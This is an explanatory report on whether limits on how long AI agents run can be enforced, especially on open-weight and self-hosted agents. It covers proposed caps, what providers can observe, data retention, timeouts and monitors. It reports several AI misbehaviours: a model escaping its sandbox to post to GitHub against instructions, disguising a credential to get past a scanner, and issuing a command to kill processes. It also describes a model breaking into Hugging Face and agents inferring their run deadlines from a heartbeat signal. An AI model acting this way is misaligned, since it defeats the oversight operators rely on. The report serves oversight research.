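# Whether limits on how long AI agents run can be enforced on open-weight and self-hosted agents

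## What is an autonomy cap, and who would have to enforce it?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal. It may read files, run commands or search the web, and it chooses each step based on the result of the last one. An autonomy cap limits how long an agent may work, or how many actions it may take, before a person has to step in. Several researchers proposed caps or similar limits in 2025 and 2026, mostly because they worried that an agent left unattended for a long time could do damage that nobody would catch in time.

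A cap could bind different parties depending on who runs the model and who runs the agent. The model developer is the organisation that trained the model. A model provider runs a model on its own servers and sells access through an API, the interface through which a customer's software sends requests. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent. One company can fill all three roles. If the model is open-weight, anyone with the hardware can download its trained parameters and run it, so the operator can keep the whole agent in house.

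### The loop and the clock

A language model on its own takes in text, produces text and stops. It becomes an agent when a second piece of software, the scaffold (many engineers call it a "harness"), calls it repeatedly. Bolin (2026), who works at OpenAI, describes this cycle for the company's programming agent, Codex, in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The scaffold assembles a prompt from the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. For a tool call, the scaffold runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again. The cycle ends when the model returns a final message, and by then the scaffold may have run hundreds of commands.

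Codex sends the conversation so far with every request, or a compacted version once it grows too long. OpenAI chose this design partly so that the server could answer each request without a record of earlier ones. A six-hour run therefore reaches the server as a long series of separate requests. The scaffold keeps track of which requests belong together, when the first one was sent, and whether a person has typed anything since.

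Existing limits are set in the agent loop. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, offers its loop as a software package that developers can build into their own programs. Its documentation lists two settings that end a run early: a maximum number of turns, where a turn is one pass through the loop, and a maximum spend in dollars. The operator chooses both. If neither is set, the loop runs until the model finishes by itself. Anthropic warns that this can take a long time on open-ended requests and recommends a budget as a default for agents in production. Its example of a one-off job sets a limit of 20 turns with a few characters in the operator's own code. Even when an operator sets these limits, they are not exact. If a user's message is still waiting when the turn limit is reached, the count starts again for that message, while the spending total carries on. Spending can also exceed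 its cap by the cost of one response, plus whatever any helper agents spend before they stop.

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of agent design, treats the level of autonomy as a setting of the scaffold, which operators can adjust for each task and each tool. A timer in the scaffold can start a run as well as stop one. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an agent that begins an unsupervised session once the user has been away for more than 30 minutes. It then picks its own tasks, which its policy limits to inspection, reporting, building tools and reversible maintenance.

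The model might be able to keep the time instead, and Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested something close to this in *AgentTime*. They took 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks and told the agent to work on each for a stated period, from about a minute to 60 hours. They point out that a language model has no internal clock and can only infer the time from its context, though these agents could look it up with a tool. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ended 63% of its runs within 5% of the requested time, compared with 4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. When the requested time on the same task grew 16-fold, Astra worked about 12 times longer and Fable about twice as long. Swapping the two companies' scaffolds changed the results much less than swapping the models, so a model's training seems to matter a good deal for whether it keeps to a requested time, even though the clock is outside the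 model.

The study did not directly test a cap, because it asked agents to fill a period rather than stop at a limit, but its findings on overruns still apply to caps. On the shortest request for each task, Fable ran long 79% of the time, typically by a factor of 1.8. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko measured runs with a timer outside the sandbox, which the agent could neither see nor change, and set a hidden cutoff that 41 runs hit. They had another reason to be cautious about clocks that agents can reach, because an investigation had found agents, believed to come from internal OpenAI runs, using an outside "heartbeat" signal to work out when their runs would end.

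### Run time and task horizon

Any cap has to distinguish run time from task horizon. Run time is the clock time an agent works without human input. The task horizon, a measure that the testing organisation METR made well known, is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. In the same study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Fable to work on one open-ended optimisation problem for 10, 40 and 150 minutes, and it stopped after 3.6, 12 and 61. The longest run was 17 times the shortest, but a skilled person would have needed the same time for the problem in all three cases, and task horizons are measured in that human time.

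A two-hour cap therefore does not limit an agent to tasks that take a person two hours, since an agent that does a day of human work in twenty minutes never reaches the cap. An agent can also run for hours while doing nothing. Of 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, 14 explicitly slept after they appeared to have finished, presumably to use up the requested time. This is one argument for limiting the number of actions instead of the running time.

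### Osogami's rule of T and T−1

The most developed proposal for a cap counts actions. In *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, a position paper from IBM Research in Tokyo, Osogami (2025) argues that regulators should limit agents by the extent of their autonomous operation, regardless of what went into building them. He calls a sequence of actions "acceptable" if it carries low existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or irreversible global catastrophe, and "strongly acceptable" if that risk is very low. In the simplest version of his rule, a sequence of length T is acceptable once there is enough empirical evidence that all sequences of length T−1 are strongly acceptable from any starting state of the world. Agents may then take up to T consecutive actions by themselves. An agent that has not reached its goal by then consults a human and continues under careful supervision.

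If experience shows that runs of 99 actions are very safe, operators could let their agents take 100. The limit would then stay at 100 until there is evidence that runs of that length are very safe too. Osogami says he intends this to slow the growth of autonomy.

Osogami focuses on action sequences after ruling out the alternatives. Developers can remove plainly dangerous actions from an agent's permitted actions, and a short combination of harmless actions is not much riskier than each alone, but nobody can be sure that a sequence of thousands or millions of optimised steps is safe. Safety research usually judges an action by the state of the world in which it happens. He thinks this is hopeless for extinction risks because no one knows which features of the world to watch, whereas an agent can observe its own actions.

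Computation is the other candidate, and existing law already uses it. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities when its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Osogami considers training compute a fair guide to ordinary language models and a poor one to agents that gain much of their ability by reasoning at the moment of use. The obvious repair would be to limit that later computation, the inference compute, as well. He gives four reasons against relying on it:

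- Researchers understand far less well how capability grows with inference compute than how it grows with training compute.
- Several parties can run the same agent in parallel, perhaps without knowing of one another, and each extra run raises the chance that one of them finds a dangerous loophole.
- It is unclear what a single run is, since one run can store its results and another can pick them up.
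- Agents that keep learning blur the line between training and inference.

The second and third of these problems also apply to action sequences. Ten agents that take 100 actions each may together do what a cap of 100 was meant to prevent. To address this, Osogami extends the rule from sequences to graphs that join the actions of cooperating agents. Under the extended rule, a graph of size N is acceptable if all graphs of size N−1 are strongly acceptable. A central controller could track the size of such a graph. Agents without a controller would have to report their actions to each other, and Osogami says he has no solution for agents that collaborate by chance. He does not resolve the problem of stored results, although there is an obvious case for treating a run that starts from another run's notes as the same run.

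The rule itself has two further weak points. First, going from T−1 to T is safe only if risk rises smoothly with length, and Osogami's own introduction mentions agents that might behave harmlessly until some predetermined date. A record of good short runs is little evidence of how those agents would behave later. Second, the rule depends on how actions are counted. Osogami suggests counting only actions with a tangible effect outside the agent, such as API calls, and would let developers and deployers define the measure in what they file with the regulator. He expects, surely correctly, that they would choose definitions under which the agent can do useful work. Such a definition could count launching a long program as one action, so a regulator would have to read these filings with some suspicion.

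The filing has three parts: the actions the agent may take, the autonomy limit and how the developer measures it, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. To enforce the limit, Osogami proposes that the agent track its own actions and shut down at the cap, perhaps because its objective function includes the limit. He concedes that this cannot stop malicious parties from getting around the rules, so he relies on legal penalties for developers and deployers who do not comply.

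### Ceilings on agency, and later proposals

Some proposals that sound like autonomy caps limit something other than hours or action counts. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, call for "hard agency limits", which are ceilings on a measured property of the system. They divide agency into preference rigidity (how consistently a system sticks to its preferences across tasks), independent operation (how far it proceeds without asking) and goal persistence (how hard it keeps trying when it meets obstacles). They would measure these with linear probes, simple classifiers that estimate a property from the model's internal activations. They would then control each dimension with an "agency slider" that pushes the activations along a direction found by a probe. Policymakers could set a maximum level beyond which development or deployment must stop, much as they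 limit emissions.

Independent operation is the dimension closest to a run-time cap, but a system could score low on it and still run all night on a task that raises no questions. The proposal is untested, and Boddy and Joseph say it needs empirical validation. The slider acts on the model's internal computation, so whoever runs the model controls it, which means the provider when the model is closed and the operator when the operator has the weights.

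In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) distinguish agency from autonomy, which they define as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. For example, an agent that can only call a calculator, but does so in the background all day without supervision, has little agency and a lot of autonomy. A run-time cap would interrupt that agent but let a far more dangerous one finish if it ran quickly. The paper also argues that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, because developers can make even a very able agent consult its user before each action. A cap would make little sense if the two were not separate. The paper suggests that a third-party body issue "autonomy certificates" to agent developers, so that others know how an agent will behave.

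Work from 2026 has mostly moved toward limits that vary with the situation. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) offers a formula for the longest time a pipeline of AI systems can be expected to run without human intervention:

$$T^*_{\text{auto}} = \frac{B_{\text{eff}}}{\mu_{\text{eff}}}$$

Here $B_{\text{eff}}$ is a safety buffer, which shrinks as the minimum acceptable level of performance rises, and $\mu_{\text{eff}}$ is the rate at which performance drifts downward. If, for illustration, the buffer is 0.2 and the drift is 0.01 an hour, a person should check on the agent within 20 hours. The formula holds when steady drift dominates. When random noise dominates instead, the average time to failure is infinite in the paper's idealised model, so the paper uses medians and other quantiles.

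*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) treats autonomy inside a company as a "budgeted privilege". Each task uses money, risk tolerance and human attention. The organisation decides how to weight these three, subtracts them from each plan's expected value, and picks the plan with the highest result. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is closer to Osogami. It asks developers to build in mechanisms that make agents pause and request human input, and to relax approval requirements only as an agent's record justifies it. Where agents delegate to other agents, it makes whoever operates the orchestration layer (the scaffold on top) responsible for coherent oversight. The document is guidance, and its oversight principle lets those who deploy an agent decide how long it runs.

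Legislators have focused on stopping agents and recording what they do. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* reports that two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be technically able to halt them. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would require agents that represent consumers to register with the Federal Trade Commission and keep real-time records of their actions for the user. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that the EU AI Act has no legal definition of an agent, so a European rule on agents would first need to provide one.

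After the Hugging Face break-in, several US banks tightened control of the agents they run themselves. The measures included a limit on how long agents can keep working, according to Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*. The article relies on one unnamed source for that detail and doesn't give the number of hours.

### What enforcement needs

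Whatever the unit, a cap that binds an unwilling operator needs four things.

Someone has to be able to see whether the agent is still running and when a person last stepped in. If the rule is to bind operators who would not comply voluntarily, the observer has to be someone other than the operator.

Someone has to be able to stop the agent. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* points out that telling an agent to stop does little if it can keep using its tools. It recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation checks that an agent ordered to stop has lost its access to systems and is doing nothing more, including when it works in a team with other agents.

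There has to be an identifiable duty holder, a person or company the rule applies to. IT Brew raises the question of who that would be for business software, where the vendor and the customer's chief information officer could each claim the authority to stop an agent, or each leave it to the other.

There also has to be a sanction, something the duty holder loses by ignoring the rule. It depends on the other three, since nobody can penalise an undetected breach or an operator they can't identify.

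Osogami's scheme makes the developer or deployer who files the limit responsible for it, and backs the limit with penalties. It relies on the agent's own software to observe the agent and stop it, which is reasonable where the party running the software wants the cap to work. The banks have all four elements in-house. They can watch their agents and cut them off, and they know which member of staff is responsible and can discipline that person. For them, it matters little whether the underlying model is open or closed.

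### Five ways of running an agent

For everyone else, the answer depends on who runs each part of the agent loop. Anthropic distinguishes several of its developer products partly by who runs the agent. Open-weight models add two more parties, a model host that serves other developers' models over an API and a compute provider that rents out the machines models run on. The table takes the strict view and shows what someone other than the operator could do in each arrangement. Its marks follow from who runs which part of the loop.

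| Way of running the agent | Can an outsider observe the run? | Can an outsider stop it? | Is there an identifiable duty holder? | Is a sanction within reach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vendor's own agent product | Yes: the vendor wrote the scaffold and serves the model | Yes: the vendor can end the session or the account | Yes: the vendor | Yes: penalties for the vendor, loss of the account for the operator |
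| A provider's API under the operator's scaffold | Partly: the provider receives the requests but does not run the loop | Partly: the provider can refuse requests but cannot make the scaffold wait for a person | Yes: the provider, and the customer on the account | Yes: as above |
| An open-weight model at a model host | Partly: the host receives the requests | Partly: the host can refuse requests, but the same model is available elsewhere | Partly: the host and its customer, while the model developer has dropped out | Partly: loss of one account among several possible ones |
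| An open-weight model on rented machines | Hardly: the compute provider knows who rents the machine, and little of what the agent does | Partly: the compute provider can end the rental | Partly: the customer on the contract | Partly: loss of the rental |
| An open-weight model on the operator's own machines | No | No | Only if someone can find out who the operator is | Only through the law, after the fact |

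The first row's marks are a little generous, because a vendor's product need not run on the vendor's machines. Codex CLI runs on the user's own computer, and its code is public. Bolin explains that the address it sends requests to is a setting, so it works with any server that implements the same interface. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) calls it "LLM agnostic" for that reason. The same scaffold can therefore appear in any row of the table. The first row's marks are most reliable where the vendor hosts both the loop and the model.

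Each step down the table leaves fewer parties who could enforce a cap. From the third row on, the model developer cannot do so, because it cannot recall weights it has published. When the model runs on rented machines, nobody outside receives the text of the requests, and when it runs on the operator's own hardware, there is also no supplier to ask to intervene. Agents in the last two rows are self-hosted in the strict sense, with both the scaffold and the model on machines the operator controls. An agent whose operator writes the scaffold but buys the model's answers from a provider is self-hosted only in a looser sense, and most of what a provider could do about a long run is still possible.

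How much that amounts to is less clear than "partly" suggests. The provider in the second row receives every request the agent makes, and Anthropic has studied agent use from that position. But the requests arrive one at a time from a program the provider didn't write, and a stateless request need not include any sign that it is the four-hundredth in a run that began the previous evening.

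## What can a model provider see of an agent that runs for hours?

When an operator's scaffold calls a provider's API, the provider learns which account is calling, when the request arrived, and everything the model needs to choose its next step. Anthropic's developer documentation gives the example of a programming agent that has to fix a failing test. The request contains the agent's standing instructions, the user's original message, the model's earlier call to a file-reading tool (with the path of the file), and what the tool returned. A full request also lists the tools the model may use. The provider has the model's answers too, because its servers generate them.

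The scaffold resends the conversation with each request, so a late request usually contains most of what the agent has done so far. The two-hundredth request would include the previous 199 steps, unless the scaffold had replaced the older ones with a summary. The text can also show which scaffold sent it. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes an attack that privacy testers at Imperial College London carried out, at Anthropic's request, on research data before its release in August 2026. The testers had only short descriptions of groups of conversations, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project because its description contained phrases from the project's software. The requests themselves would presumably reveal more.

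### What the request leaves out

The provider sees the model call a tool and, in the next request, the text that the scaffold sends back, but it does not see what the tool did. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use agents built on its Claude models, Anthropic says it cannot tell whether the financial trades Claude orders take place, and some may be simulations. Several of the riskiest groups of actions in the study looked like security tests, but Anthropic could not confirm that from the requests alone.

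A model provider does not know whether a person reviewed an agent's work. An agent that seems to act alone may have a reviewer who checks every change before it goes live. In Anthropic's message format, tool results have the same "user" label as text a person types, so the label does not show when a person last stepped in. Even text written by a person may not be a sign of oversight, since it may be there only because the agent's job is to moderate it.

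A request also does not have to include an identifier for its job, but a provider cannot cap run time without knowing that a request at 10 p.m. and another at 3 a.m. came from the same run.

### What Anthropic could measure, and where

Anthropic's February 2026 study drew on Claude Code, its own programming agent, and its public API. In Claude Code, Anthropic can follow a piece of work from start to finish. Thousands of customers use the API to run agents that Anthropic did not design.

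In Claude Code, it measured the length of each turn, meaning everything Claude does from when it starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. Such a turn may take many passes through the loop, whereas the turn limit in Anthropic's software package for developers counts single passes. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was similarly stable. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

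That increase was smooth across several model releases. Anthropic would have expected a jump at each launch if better models were the only cause, so it suspects that experienced users also came to trust the tool with more ambitious work and that the product was improving. After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic guesses that a doubling of the user base changed the mix of sessions, and that people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work tasks.

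Anthropic calls turn length an imperfect proxy for autonomy. The same work takes less time with a faster model or with helper agents working in parallel. A faster mode that Anthropic had recently released for one model produced output 2.5 times as quickly, so a cap written in minutes would have allowed more work after that release than before it.

Because Anthropic wrote the scaffold, it could also see how people supervised the agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic reads this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and in 17% of interruptions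 Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones.

Anthropic examined tool calls on its public API one at a time, because it has "no reliable way to link independent requests to our public API" into sessions. It took a random sample of 998,481 calls, and for each one Claude read the surrounding context and rated the action's risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. Anthropic then grouped similar actions and averaged their scores. Automated health checks on computer systems averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, and cryptocurrency trading averaged 7.7 and 2.2. Software engineering made up nearly half of all calls.

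In Anthropic's sample, about 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible, typically an email to a customer.

Claude made all the classifications behind these numbers. Privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from reading the underlying data, although they checked the results against internal data where they could. In those checks, Claude was nearly always right when it judged that no human was involved, but it sometimes found a human where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. The estimates also miss any review that happens after the agent's work, because it leaves no trace in the request. It is hard to say which error is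 larger. Estimated human involvement falls as tasks get harder, from 87% of calls on minimal-complexity tasks to 67% on high-complexity ones, and long runs are presumably most common on the harder tasks.

Because Anthropic samples calls, an agent that makes a thousand calls is a thousand times as likely to appear as an agent that makes one. The percentages therefore describe activity, not agents. Anthropic also leaves out groups of actions that only a few customers perform. Nobody could work out from this sample how many agents on the API run for more than an hour.

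Anthropic concluded that it is too early to mandate particular forms of oversight, and that requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. A mandatory check-in after a fixed time is a milder rule, but the same objection partly applies. Anthropic also sells the computation that long runs use, so it is not a neutral judge.

Anthropic's next study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers only Claude Code, which it could see. It draws on about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Each user message led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Messages from novices led to about five actions and messages from experts to about twelve. Both studies looked at interactive sessions, in which a person types messages. Anthropic acknowledges in the second that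 non-interactive use, which it left out, is a substantial share of activity. This is a serious gap for assessing time limits, because the published data omit the unattended runs that such limits are meant for. A two-hour limit would affect fewer than one in a thousand of the interactive turns.

Researchers outside Anthropic have had the same restriction. In a pilot programme, Anthropic let three groups, including METR, design their own studies of its usage data. METR received aggregate results from about 250,000 Claude Code conversations, none of them from business plans or API customers. However, customers can export their own Claude Code records, and outsiders can measure run time from those. *AI Agent Autonomy* (jellyfishresearch), a vendor's analysis of such records, reports that the longest-running 0.1% of agents worked for more than an hour. That is longer than Anthropic's figure, but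 the two analyses cover different customers and define a turn differently.

### One eight-hour job

Suppose an operator asks an agent at 10 p.m. to modernise an old program, and the agent finishes at 6 a.m. without further human input.

If the operator used a vendor's product such as Claude Code, the vendor's records can show one session with a single turn of 480 minutes. They contain the time of the user's only message and the commands in order. The turn is more than ten times as long as the 99.9th-percentile turn of January 2026, so the vendor could find it easily. A vendor with a two-hour cap would know at midnight that the agent had reached it.

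Suppose the operator wrote the scaffold and bought only the model's answers. An agent that sends a request every ten seconds on average would send 2,880 requests in eight hours. The real number could easily be higher. Anthropic's figures of ten actions per message and 45 seconds for the median turn suggest closer to five seconds per action, although the first figure is a mean and the second a median, from different samples. Helper agents would add more requests.

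Customers rarely run just one agent. If 40 such jobs run on the same account overnight, the provider receives about 115,000 requests, or four a second. It would receive the same number if 1,920 agents had each worked for ten minutes. The provider therefore can't tell long-running agents from many short ones by counting an account's requests, and has to look at their content.

A provider can use content to link the requests in a run for a while, because each request normally begins with the whole of the one before it. But a model can take in only so much text at once, and an agent that works all night will reach that limit several times. For most workloads, Anthropic recommends having the model summarise the session and starting the next request with that summary and the next instruction. To the provider, that request looks much like the start of a new conversation. Helper agents make linking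 harder still, since each has its own conversation. Anthropic doesn't explain in its study why it found no reliable way to link requests, but ordinary features like these would be enough to make it difficult.

### Contracts without data retention

A provider can compare requests made hours apart only if it still has the earlier ones. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days to monitor abuse, or longer if the law requires it or it needs them to prevent harm. These logs may include prompts, responses and the results of automated classifiers. Customers can apply for zero data retention, under which OpenAI leaves their content out of the logs. A provider can still check each of these customers' requests while answering it, but it can't go back to the text afterwards. It presumably keeps what it needs for billing, such as the number of requests and their times, but these look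 the same for 40 long runs as for 1,920 short ones.

Anthropic tried to end this arrangement for its strongest models by introducing a 30-day data retention rule with Claude Fable 5. It explained in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that detecting misuse effectively requires storing data so that it can be "correlated across time and accounts". Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found it hard to use the models on those terms. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, the company changed course less than three months after launch.

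The change restores the old position for only some customers. Anthropic lets eligible customers choose zero retention when they use the Fable models for their own internal business applications. From autumn 2026 it is also phasing in a system that combines automated safety monitoring with the option to keep the monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls. Consumer plans are unaffected, because Anthropic already retained what those users type and receive. Anthropic therefore has the clearest view of individual subscribers and the weakest view of organisations that negotiated their privacy terms, which probably include some of the heaviest users of agents.

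OpenAI is trying to detect patterns without keeping the text. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI was testing with early customers in August 2026. It looks for misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal. Any such system has to work out which interactions are related, which is part of what a run-time cap needs. But this one is meant to catch misuse, which doesn't include an agent working all night on an old program.

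### When the provider runs the agent

A provider can see more of a long run if it hosts the agent's scaffold as well as the model. It then starts the loop, executes the commands and must store the state of the job between steps. It therefore knows when the job started and ended, when new messages arrived from outside, and what each command actually returned, without relying on the customer's report. It still can't see what happens beyond its machines, including the effects of a call to another company's service and whether anyone reads the result.

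The closest published example of a provider using this position comes from a company's internal use of its own model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that OpenAI built to work by itself for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model did things that OpenAI's pre-release tests had not revealed. In one test, its instructions were to post its results only to the company's Slack. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results on GitHub because the benchmark's instructions required it. Earlier models had given up instead. In another case, a scanner blocked the model's attempt to use a credential, and the model disguised the credential to get it past the scanner.

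OpenAI concluded that checking actions one at a time isn't enough for runs of hours, days or weeks, because each step can look acceptable while the full sequence produces a result nobody would approve. It paused access and built a monitor that reviews everything the agent has done in the run so far. If the monitor finds signs that the agent is getting around a user's constraint or a safety boundary, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs, which had been a weakness, and gave users a fuller view of the agent's actions.

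OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a few situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than were caught before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. That rating seems too lenient for one missed action, a command to kill every process the model was allowed to kill on its machine, which did no harm only because it timed out. The replays were also inexact, since the model does not always repeat its earlier behaviour. After the test, OpenAI restored limited internal access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks that followed.

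This monitoring covers OpenAI's staff using the company's own model in a scaffold it controls. The report does not extend the monitor to customers who call the API from their own software. Suspicious behaviour triggers the monitor, so an agent that behaves well could run for a week without a pause, and the monitor is therefore not an autonomy cap. But it can follow a whole run, stop it and bring in a person, and a cap would need the same abilities.

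### Linking requests since the study

Anthropic's study called for privacy-preserving methods of linking requests into sessions, and asked the rest of the industry to help develop them. Some of what has appeared since comes from the scaffold. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code gateway compatibility guide*, each request from Claude Code now carries an identifier for its session. Requests from helper agents carry an identifier for the helper as well, and for its parent if one helper started another. When Claude Code connects directly to Anthropic's API, recent versions also send the following by default:

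- a label for the kind of request, such as the main conversation, a helper agent or a summary
- a random identifier shared by all requests that serve the same user prompt, including those from helpers
- the time each tool took to run, without the time spent waiting for a person's permission

These labels contain no prompt text, and they would make the overnight job easy to measure. Anthropic could group the requests that share a prompt identifier and calculate the time between the first and the last. The identifier would not prove that a person typed the prompt, since a script can also start an agent. Operators can switch these labels off, and they are off by default when requests go through an intermediary.

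Some of Claude's answers include a "thinking block", an encrypted record of the model's reasoning, which the scaffold sends back with the next request. On newer models, the API checks that the instructions, tools and messages before each block have not changed. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that this check is a defence against distillation, which means training another model on Claude's output without permission. The check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and on several other models only to accounts created since 31 August 2026. On some models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can read it.

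Each thinking block records the one before it, so the requests in a conversation form a chain that the provider can verify. Anthropic does not present this as a way to measure sessions, but it is better evidence that two requests belong together than similar text is. The chain ends when the scaffold replaces the conversation with a summary, so the overnight job would appear as several shorter chains. If the operator uses Anthropic's summarising service, Anthropic writes the summary and could in principle link the chains before and after it.

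For scaffolds that a provider did not write, linking requests still depends on what the scaffolds' developers choose to send. NVIDIA's *Session IDs* explains that Dynamo, the company's software for running models on one's own servers, recognises the identifiers that Claude Code and other common programming agents send. Developers of other software are asked to add an identifier to each request. The identifier does not by itself change how the server handles the request. According to the documentation for LLM Gateway, a service that passes requests on to several providers, a request sent without an identifier "simply has no session".

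Operators have reasons to send a session identifier, which lets a company see what each job and each helper agent costs. They can also save money by keeping the conversation history unchanged, so that earlier computation can be reused. Most businesses will probably label their sessions for their own convenience, so a provider could learn a lot about ordinary long runs, but much less about runs whose operators don't want them measured.

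## What can a provider limit when the customer wrote the scaffold?

Model providers already end long sessions, slow down accounts that send too many requests, cut off accounts that spend too much, reserve some models for approved customers, and write rules into their contracts. Only session timeouts limit time directly, and they work only if the provider runs the scaffold. The other limits also apply to customers who wrote their own scaffold, but they restrict requests, tokens, money or people, and a provider can't tell from any of those how long an agent has been working.

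### Session timeouts

GitHub, the code-hosting platform, sells an agent that works on a customer's code in a temporary environment on GitHub's servers. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, a session can last at most 59 minutes, and customers can shorten that limit but not extend it. GitHub advises customers to break longer jobs into smaller tasks. The limit may no longer cover every session, because the agent can now also work in a separate cloud sandbox, and GitHub's troubleshooting guide mentions a one-hour timeout only for sessions on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated jobs.

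Mistral, a French model developer, allows more time. Under Mistral's *Limits and lifecycle*, a session of its hosted programming agent, Vibe Code Web, can run for up to 24 hours, but it ends sooner if the agent asks the user a question and gets no reply for three hours. So when the user is away, an agent that asks a question in its first minute runs for about three hours and one that asks nothing can run for 24, even though an autonomy cap is meant to limit how long an agent works without human input. When Mistral launched the product in May 2026, users could not yet cancel or interrupt a session, so the timeout was one of the few things that would end a run that had gone wrong.

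In Claude Code, users can have the agent repeat an instruction at intervals, for example to check whether a long job has finished. Anthropic makes these recurring tasks expire after seven days, so that a forgotten one can't run forever. Users who need more time can set the task up again or use one of Anthropic's more durable scheduling services.

All of these timeouts limit a single session, but a job can continue across several. Mistral deletes the sandbox when a session ends, but the code the agent has already sent to the customer's repository stays there, and the user can start a new session to continue. Paid users can start 100 sessions a day. GitHub's customers can also have sessions start on a schedule or in response to an event, so a person doesn't always have to start the next one. A timeout therefore caps autonomy only if a person has to start the next session. GitHub or Mistral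 could require that in its own product, because it receives every request to start a session.

### Why a timeout does not carry over to an API

GitHub can end an agent's session by shutting down its environment, because the session runs on GitHub's servers. A provider that sells only the model's answers has no such environment to shut down, because the loop, the files and the agent's notes are all on the customer's side.

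The provider could refuse the agent's next request. To enforce a two-hour limit this way, it has to know that the request belongs to a run that began two hours earlier, which is difficult when the scaffold does not label requests by run. Even a correct refusal would not fully cap the run, because any command the agent has already started keeps running on the customer's machine. If the provider starts answering again after an hour, the agent may resume without anyone having checked its work.

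Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers an arrangement in between, in which the customer writes the scaffold and AWS runs it. According to AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore lifecycle settings*, each session gets its own virtual machine, which by default shuts down after 15 idle minutes or eight hours in total. Nobody can reset the eight-hour clock once the machine has started, but the session can continue on a new machine, so the limit applies only to each machine. AWS describes the settings as a way to clean up idle sessions and save resources. In August 2026 it added a second type of machine on which sessions can last up to 14 days (Tarre, 2026, *Amazon launches runtime instances for Bedrock agents*).

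Customers can also put a timer in their own scaffold. Docker, which makes widely used software for packaging and running programs, has agent software that lets an operator limit a run by working time, money or tokens (*Budget*). As in Anthropic's package for developers, no limit applies unless the operator sets one.

### When one agent continues another's work

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, written before most of these products existed, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) proposed that deployers, the companies that run AI systems and serve them to users, keep logs of what agents do. A log could include how long an agent has been running, how much computation it has used, and whether it writes to an external memory. Deployers could use this information to limit the lifetimes of certain agents, but a user could then run another agent for the same purpose, perhaps with the same inputs and memory.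 Chan and colleagues concluded that deployers may have to keep logs long after an agent has finished, and combine the logs of different agents when one can be seen as a continuation of another.

A cap on each agent's lifetime would have little effect on the work if agents could pass stored results to their successors. Ten agents working in succession for 55 minutes each would do more than nine hours of work, though none would run for a full hour. Osogami's proposal to limit action sequences has the same problem.

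A provider that combines logs needs a rule for when two runs count as one job. Identical inputs and memory would be strong evidence that they do. A shared project would be much weaker evidence, because a programmer who reviews the agent's work every morning and gives it new instructions also produces a long chain of related runs. A cap is meant to make people do this kind of review, but a provider cannot see from an API request whether it happened. So even a provider with perfect logs could show that work continued without showing that anyone had broken the rule.

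The provider must also have kept the logs, which zero-retention contracts rule out. Some of these contracts allow a short delay before deletion. Chan and colleagues cite Google, whose no-logging option for language models still kept logs for 72 hours in 2024. That would be long enough to connect one night's agent with the next night's, if Google's terms allowed that use of the logs.

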